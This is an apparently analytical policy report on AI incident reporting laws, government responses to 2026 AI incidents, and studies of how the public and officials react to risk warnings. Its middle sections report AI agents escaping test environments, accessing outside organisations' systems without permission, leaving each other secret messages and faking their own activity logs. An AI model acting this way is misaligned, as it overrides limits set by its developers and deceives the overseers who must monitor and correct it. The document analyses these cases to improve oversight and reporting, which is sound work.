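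The companies set the first deadlines when they met officials on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They would also announce how they planned to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls would follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

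The promise about unexpected access matches what happened at Hugging Face, which is the best evidence that the incidents influenced the accord. But none of the deadlines CNA lists requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so legislators and competitors may learn that an audit took place without learning whether the controls work.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Advocates quickly brought it proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted companies to tell the government how much they use AI to build new models, DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

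The founding memorandum of the Justice Department's separate task force is mainly about protecting American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, fraudsters and other lawbreakers, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". This mission does not easily cover a developer whose own agents cause damage during a test, though it might if prosecutors thought the developer had been reckless.

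#### Britain's parliamentary inquiry

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and has no legal right to see them. Parliament was already pressing for legislation on other grounds. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate government action, citing harms such as sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places.

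On October 13, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its announcement of the inquiry, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), mentioned whistleblowers, resignations and warnings from senior security figures. The breach was therefore one of several reasons for the committee's concern.

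The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argued that AI agents had escaped test environments and accessed government systems, and that this had damaged the trust Britain needed to benefit from AI. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on safety claims and powers to stop a release.

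Developers assured a House of Commons select committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training, block releases and suspend services, but only Parliament can create these powers.

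#### A warning and an attack in the same week

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute that weekend. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that Burnham said in the same hearing that someone had used AI tools in a major cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He also announced the Cabinet committee.

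Since the letter and the attack came at the same time, nobody outside the government can tell which mattered more. The letter was about controlling increasingly capable systems, including AI that builds better AI, while the attack appeared to be ordinary misuse by an unidentified attacker. So the attack didn't confirm the institute's forecast, but it may have made MPs more willing to listen to it.

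Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown, so part of the rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. He wants other countries to agree to safeguards, including duties to disclose risks and report incidents, at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

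### Whether incidents moved governments further than assessments

More institutions responded to the incidents than to any single assessment. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview mainly reached financial officials, security agencies and the White House. After July, prosecutors, legislators and parliamentary committees also became involved. The harm was easy to understand because there was an outside victim, and people didn't have to trust a company's probability estimate to believe the attack had happened.

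But by early December, the incidents had led to no known intervention against a developer. The only known order against a particular frontier model, Fable 5, came earlier and followed a bypass that had not been shown to harm anyone. If governments acted mainly in response to actual damage, the Hugging Face breach should have been more likely than the bypass to bring an order.

One explanation is that OpenAI had already tightened its own controls, as developers in the earlier cases had done without being ordered to. Another is that existing powers were poorly suited to the breach. Officials used export controls to stop foreigners from using Fable 5, but a model under internal test has few outside users to cut off. New laws may still follow, since they can take years to pass.

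Incidents and assessments also influenced each other, which complicates the comparison. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating partly because of its models' intrusions, and OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. An official who supported the accord at the end of that month could have been responding to any of these. The incidents probably increased the demand for rules, but they did not show that damage alone is enough to produce binding rules.

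### What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena divide the definition into four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as a catastrophe or an injury after someone steals a model's weights. An event counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

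The fourth category covers a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The developer must report the deception only if it happened outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| Law | What the developer must disclose | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
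| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use of models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
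| SB 53 | How the company assesses and handles catastrophic risk, and whether outsiders reviewed this | The public | In a report on the model |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes California's 15-day rule, and ObjectSecurity gives the 24-hour limit. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the text containing the quarterly duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, gives New York's shorter deadline. New York's law takes effect only on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could not have applied to the breach.

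SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. These companies could easily afford a fine of less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the law probably depends more on the embarrassment of a public violation than on the fine.

CNA explains that no general federal law requires an AI developer to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has rules on leaked personal data. These rules protect investors and people whose data is leaked, so a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

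### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. It caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could have applied.

In July, Arnold and Llerena considered each part of that category and thought it uncertain whether the breach qualified. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to complete their task. The test was designed to measure hacking ability rather than deception, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. They thought the last part, a materially higher risk of catastrophe, would be the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did little measurable damage and fell far short of a mass-casualty event.

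Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. According to Mission Local, METR reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had already given the state's view. A 15-day deadline counted from July 21 would have expired on August 5, about three weeks before METR's report.

A basic weakness in the law is that whether an incident is reportable can depend on what the agents did to hide their actions, which a company may learn only after a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before reporting. They suggest a short notice soon after the event and a detailed report later.

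Waiting for harm also means missing many warnings. If, hypothetically, one escape in 200 caused harm serious enough to report, on average 199 escapes would go unreported before the first one that qualified. A state that also collected reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, could notice the pattern much sooner. The field has no agreed definition of an incident, but the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses.

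#### What the European Union learned

OpenAI notified the EU of its breach of another company, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California officials, however, thought their state had no right to a report, even though OpenAI is based there. The notice doesn't prove that EU law required one, because a company may report an incident as a precaution.

EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a notice, nor do they require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials might get some information from the EU. Arnold and Llerena recommend using this route.

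### What the laws have produced so far

The Carnegie Endowment published the most detailed study of SB 53 in November. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) and a group led by Scott Singer describe the law as a way out of a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early but may act too late if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose their reasons, and giving officials a role in checking their claims.

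The study credits the law with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws and calls it a "critical first step". It also concludes that California must improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Singer helped write the 2025 California report that proposed this approach, and neither Singer nor some of the other writers are neutral about it, which makes their criticism of its weaknesses somewhat more credible.

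Outsiders can't yet measure how much useful evidence the law has produced. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state won't publish its first anonymised summaries until 2027. If companies have sent the required summaries of internal risks, officials may know much more than they did in 2025. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

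Before California's law took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford study regularly issued incident reports, and that average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year. Repeating the study would give a rough measure of the law's effect, though any improvement would also partly reflect the EU rules and public pressure after July.

#### Problems with checking and enforcement

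SB 53 makes companies legally responsible for following their own published policies. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether they do. Enforcement has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and officials who suspect a violation.

A law that enforces companies' own promises is only as clear as those promises, so companies may benefit from writing them vaguely. In an early dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied and that the relevant wording in its safety policy was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation.

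The quarterly summaries may also discourage companies from testing, as other disclosure duties can, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that such duties need minimum requirements for the assessment itself.

Even a full report might change little. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. If OpenAI had reported the breach under SB 53, state officials could have asked questions and warned others, but probably could not have ordered the company to stop testing.

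Federal officials have more national security expertise and more power to act than state officials, but Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict state officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal models. They give the example of a report kept within an Illinois agency. In such cases, the federal officials who could use the information don't receive it.

### Proposals to widen reporting

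GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. Kara would also require independent investigations of the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and plan repairs that officials could check. Kara also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that come forward, to encourage frank and early reports.

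The review of the Hugging Face breach shows why independence matters, because OpenAI decided which questions the reviewers could ask. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. They still uncovered facts that nobody outside the company could have found alone.

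OpenAI has itself now asked California to broaden the law to cover behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. This change would probably have covered the breach, but it is narrower than GovAI's proposal because an agent that escaped its test environment and was caught before it threatened another organisation might still go unreported.

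Some people involved in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required annual outside audits, think the state missed a better option when Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the breach. He is running for Congress, which gives him an interest in saying so, and an annual audit might not have caught a flaw in one test. The governor's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

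The main objection to wider reporting is that officials could receive a lot of information and learn little from it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for focusing on demonstrated risks. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that disclosure mandates can backfire, and that he preferred reports on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also feared that reports would lead to lawsuits. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, answered that a well-designed system would reduce that danger, because companies could use their reports to show they had acted reasonably.

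Thierer's preference for specific capabilities is compatible with reporting some near misses. A rule could require a notice whenever a model gained access to an outside organisation's systems without permission, whether or not it did any damage. Companies can check this more easily than whether a model was deceptive or whether the chance of a catastrophe had risen. The rule would have covered the breaches at Hugging Face and at the three organisations Anthropic's models entered, without making every failed test reportable. But a developer can report only the access it knows about, and in several of these cases someone else noticed first or the developer didn't look until months later.

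## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to stated risks

Even when the law requires a company to report a risk, readers may not understand the report or act on it. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly using statements about climate change or general news about AI rather than anything like a Risk Report.

### How readers interpret words such as "very low"

The best evidence on how people read verbal ratings comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33 percent and "very unlikely" as one below 10 percent.

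Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms this way. They asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability the report's writers had in mind. One group saw only the words, a second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and two others saw a range of numbers next to each term.

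Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the panel's upper limit for "very unlikely". With numbers next to the words, the medians fell to 17 percent for "very unlikely" and 24 percent for "unlikely". The share of estimates outside the panel's definitions fell from 53 to 41 percent.

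Some sentences contained confusing double negatives, which may have raised the estimates. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain much of the result.

The table of definitions helped less than numbers in the text. The researchers also asked readers for the lowest and highest probability each sentence could mean. For the four main terms, the range a reader gave fell entirely within the panel's definition in 13.5 percent of cases with the table and 6.1 percent without it. An AI company that defined "very low" in an appendix could therefore expect many readers to still misjudge the term.

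*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) supports these results with a much larger experiment, on almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants saw the panel's probability terms either with its table of definitions or with numbers beside them in the text. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Numbers in the text brought their estimates closer to the definitions and helped them tell the terms apart.

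The panel's definitions were part of the problem. Budescu and his colleagues based new ones on how Americans use the words in daily life, then checked them against the answers of Australian and British participants. About 40 percent of the answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26 percent for the panel's.

If people read AI risk ratings the same way, they will overestimate risks that a company calls low and underestimate those it calls high. If a company uses "very low" to mean 0.1 percent and a reader takes it to mean 17 percent, the reader's estimate is 170 times too high, and it may not change much if the company later raises the rating to "low".

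The comparison with climate reports is imperfect because the IPCC's terms describe only probability, while a risk rating usually also reflects how severe the harm would be. The IPCC also already had numerical definitions to print beside its terms, whereas an AI company would first have to choose some.

Readers who correctly understand a stated probability may still misjudge the evidence behind it. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that negative terms for low probabilities, such as "unlikely", may lead readers to doubt the evidence and the agreement among experts. A company that is confident in its findings could therefore seem unsure of them if it calls a catastrophe "unlikely".

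### Whether warnings change what people believe about AI

Warnings can make people more worried about AI, though brief ones have a small effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

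In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 percent of the scale's range. The effect in the third experiment was similar, at 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

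Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. One result in their second experiment gave this some support. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. In all conditions, people remained more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

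Longer and more forceful warnings seem to have larger effects. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 815 responses from Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either with or without language that described AI in human terms. Including this language had little or no immediate effect on their views.

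Ninety-seven participants instead read articles on the dangers of AI, which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action. These articles changed their views substantially. Hou and colleagues included them to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. They asked participants about loss of human control, the effectiveness of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, but not about support for particular laws.

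*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even larger shift among 89 people at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

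The Harvard result is the weakest evidence about the wider public. Participants chose to attend, and most already thought the risk was very high. There was also no comparison group, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Hou and colleagues' result is more convincing because they assigned people to texts at random, but they excluded anyone who failed a reading test. People who skim a news story about a system card would probably change their minds less than the people in that study did.

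None of these experiments compared a warning from a developer with the same warning from an independent evaluator, so they can't show which is more persuasive. They also didn't compare a "low" rating with a "high" one. They measured opinions soon after people read or heard the message, and the effects may fade within weeks.

### From belief to support for regulation

Someone who becomes more worried about AI doesn't necessarily want a law against it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policies and a petition for responsible development, but they report only the effects on beliefs about risk in their article.

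Surveys show a link between worry and support for regulation. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some of its uses. Support also varied with trust in institutions, but in different directions for trust in government and trust in industry. These are correlations, so they can't show that a warning would increase support for regulation. People who generally favour regulation may be quicker to see new technology as risky.

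Even if worry does cause people to support a slowdown, a brief warning might raise support only slightly. For example, if each extra point of perceived risk on a five-point scale led another 10 percent of people to support a slowdown, the 0.28-point effect of the existential-risk headlines would raise support by about 3 percentage points.

People's responses also depend on the kind of risk described. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which themes could mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers want campaigners to mobilise the public, so they had a reason to look for the most effective message but no obvious reason to prefer this result.

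A message can therefore persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe without making them want to act. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. They also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to AI appeared in August 2025. If they are right, a report on attacks against hospitals or banks would create more demand for action than one on the loss of human control, even if the stated level of risk were the same.

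Political views may also affect how people respond to a warning. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias randomly assigned 1,310 people in the European Union and the United States to read about disinformation, job losses or online child safety. Reading about disinformation or child safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals'. Liberals were more supportive of regulation overall, so conservatives may have had more room to change their minds. The participants included policymakers and members of the public, but all three risks were much more familiar than those in a frontier AI assessment.

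The way a poll presents proposed remedies can also affect how much support they get. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours a cautious approach to AI, asked 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 to choose between policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards won every comparison in which they appeared. Legislators can learn from this which option people prefer when asked to choose, but not how many would accept slower innovation or higher prices in return.

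### Whether officials act on evidence

Officials sometimes change policy when they learn about good evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and they changed their beliefs after learning the results. They valued studies with larger samples more, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

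In the second experiment, the researchers invited mayors to an information session at a national convention. The session covered research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, a simple policy with good evidence behind it, and ended with a printed summary. Informing mayors about the research made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. According to Columbia Business School, this was a 33 percent increase, measured 15 to 24 months later. These figures imply that about 30 percent of municipalities would have used the letters anyway, and about 40 percent did after the session.

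This is strong evidence that information can change what governments do, because the researchers measured policy and not just opinion. But tax reminders are cheap and bring in money, and a mayor can introduce them without defeating a powerful industry. The mayors also learned about a remedy that worked. A Risk Report mostly describes how serious a problem is, which may be much less useful to officials who don't know what to do about it. The effect of an AI assessment on legislation could easily be far smaller than 10 points.

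The closest experiment on AI measured only whether legislators paid attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, others told a story, and those sent to a control group gave background on the think tank. The researchers measured attention by counting clicks on links and attendance at a webinar.

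Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. Legislatures with more professional resources responded more strongly, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. Whether the emails emphasised economic competition or ethics made no difference.

These increases are relative, so the absolute change can be small. If 5 percent of offices would have clicked on a link anyway, a 28 percent increase would bring this to 6.4 percent. The experiment took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic in politics (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Legislators now receive many more messages about AI, so a single email may be easier to ignore. But a warning from a leading developer would be harder to ignore than one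 from a think tank.

Briefing lawmakers in person may have more effect. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), by the campaign group ControlAI, reports that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems by February 2026. ControlAI had no comparison group, and parliamentarians who were already concerned may have been more willing to meet it. Signing a public statement is also much easier than voting for a law that the government opposes. Still, the figure shows that a sizeable group in Parliament wanted binding rules before the incidents of that summer.

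### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

If an official acts on a warning and the danger doesn't materialize, the official may be slower to act on the next warning. Holden Karnofsky's fear that a company pausing alone would seem to be raising a false alarm depends partly on this effect. The AI experiments can't test it, because participants received one warning or set of warnings and never learned whether the danger was real.

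Storm warnings are easier to study than warnings about AI. Forecasters issue many of them, and residents soon learn whether the storm arrived, so researchers can compare how people respond in places with many and few false alarms. But even a strong effect might not apply to AI, because acting on an AI warning can prevent the harm. Evacuating a town doesn't stop a hurricane, so people can tell afterwards whether the forecast was right. If a developer warns of an attack and repairing software prevents it, the warning may look like a false alarm.

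AI developers also issue few serious warnings, and the harm they describe may take years to appear. Officials already have reason to suspect developers of exaggerating, so they could lose confidence in a company faster than residents lose confidence in a forecaster.

Even a reasonable official would somewhat discount warnings that follow false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful developer's warnings prove right 30 percent of the time, and an alarmist developer's prove right 5 percent of the time. The first warning has a 17.5 percent chance of being right. After three false alarms, the chance that the developer is careful falls from 50 to about 29 percent, and the chance that its next warning is right falls to about 12 percent. An official who acts only on warnings with at least a 15 percent chance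 of being right would act on the first but ignore the fourth.

This could easily be a mistake, because a careful developer would have a 34 percent chance of three false alarms in a row. Stating a probability with each warning would make this easier to see. If nothing has happened after three warnings, a developer that said "30 percent" each time still has a record quite compatible with good judgement, while one that said "dangerous" each time looks wrong.

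### What polls from 2026 can and cannot show

Polls might show whether the announcements and incidents of 2026 changed public opinion outside experiments. CBS News and YouGov surveyed Americans in May, after the Mythos announcement (*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, CBS News, 2026), and again in mid-September, after the Hugging Face breach (*Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News, 2026). Two more national polls followed in October, one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), and one by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH).

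Two older polls provide a rough baseline. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of registered voters, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a survey for the AI Policy Institute.

| Date | Source | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Axios | 72 percent prefer to slow AI development; 82 percent don't trust technology executives to regulate AI |
| December 2025 | Fox News | 63 percent are extremely or very worried about AI; about 80 percent prefer careful development |
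| May 2026 | CBS News | Two-thirds doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use |
| September 2026 | CBS News | Most worry that AI models will harm people on their own; very few want to stop AI completely |
| October 2026 | Los Angeles Times | 64 percent think AI is developing too fast |
| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | 57 percent think AI is bad for society; 73 percent see a high risk of hacking and 33 percent of human extinction |

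These polls can't show whether concern rose, because their questions differed. The difference between 72 percent in 2023 and 64 percent in October 2026 doesn't establish that fewer people now want a slowdown, because a person can prefer slower development without thinking the present pace is too fast, and the two pollsters used different samples. The two CBS surveys come closest to a repeated measure. Both found widespread concern about jobs, as did earlier CBS polls, so this concern did not begin with the events of 2026.

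Concern was already rising before 2026. The 63 percent in the Fox poll was 7 points higher than two years earlier. If that trend continued, Fox would find about 66 or 67 percent worried in December 2026, even if Anthropic and OpenAI had announced nothing. Each Fox poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two of them is about 4 points. At least 71 percent would have to be worried before we could say with much confidence that concern had risen faster than that trend.

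Support for regulation was also high before the July incidents. In a University of Pennsylvania survey described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 percent of Republicans. That survey was public by May. The AI Policy Institute finished its June poll the day before the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. The breach and the order can't have created this support, though they may have strengthened it.

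Distrust of developers is similarly old, but it doesn't always come with trust in government, and many people seem to distrust every available regulator. In September 2026, most people doubted that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. Yet when Fox asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the industry, slightly more than chose state governments (26 percent) or Congress (24 percent).

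Even a clear change between May and October would be hard to attribute to one disclosure. In those months Americans also heard about the export-control order, the employees' letter, company leaders' calls for slower development and President Trump's opposition to those calls. Local disputes over data centres and the midterm campaign added to the coverage. A better test would ask the same people the same questions before and after an announcement, and record whether they had heard of it. A pollster could also show half the sample a company's latest risk rating before asking everyone about regulation.

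### Opinion and pressure on lawmakers

A majority in a poll puts pressure on lawmakers only if lawmakers expect people to vote, campaign or donate because of the issue. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. The researchers argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, organised interests and institutions largely decide the outcome. AI may have moved up the ranking since then, given the events of 2026.

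The October polls show why politicians could agree with the public and still do little. About 80 percent of Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither had an obvious advantage to protect. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, who were also more likely to give high importance to competition with countries such as China.

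Active supporters may influence legislators more than average national opinion does. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, reports that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians in setting priorities, but that politically engaged partisans in their own states have a stronger influence. If this holds for AI, a thousand people who contact their representatives after a Risk Report could have more effect than a small rise in concern among millions.

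Data centres have already become an issue of this kind. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, and even more oppose one in their own community. The Los Angeles Times reports that data centres are prominent in major political races. Residents can see the building and know which official could block it. A reader worried by a "low" risk of misalignment in a Risk Report has no comparable decision to object to, unless the report or someone else names one.
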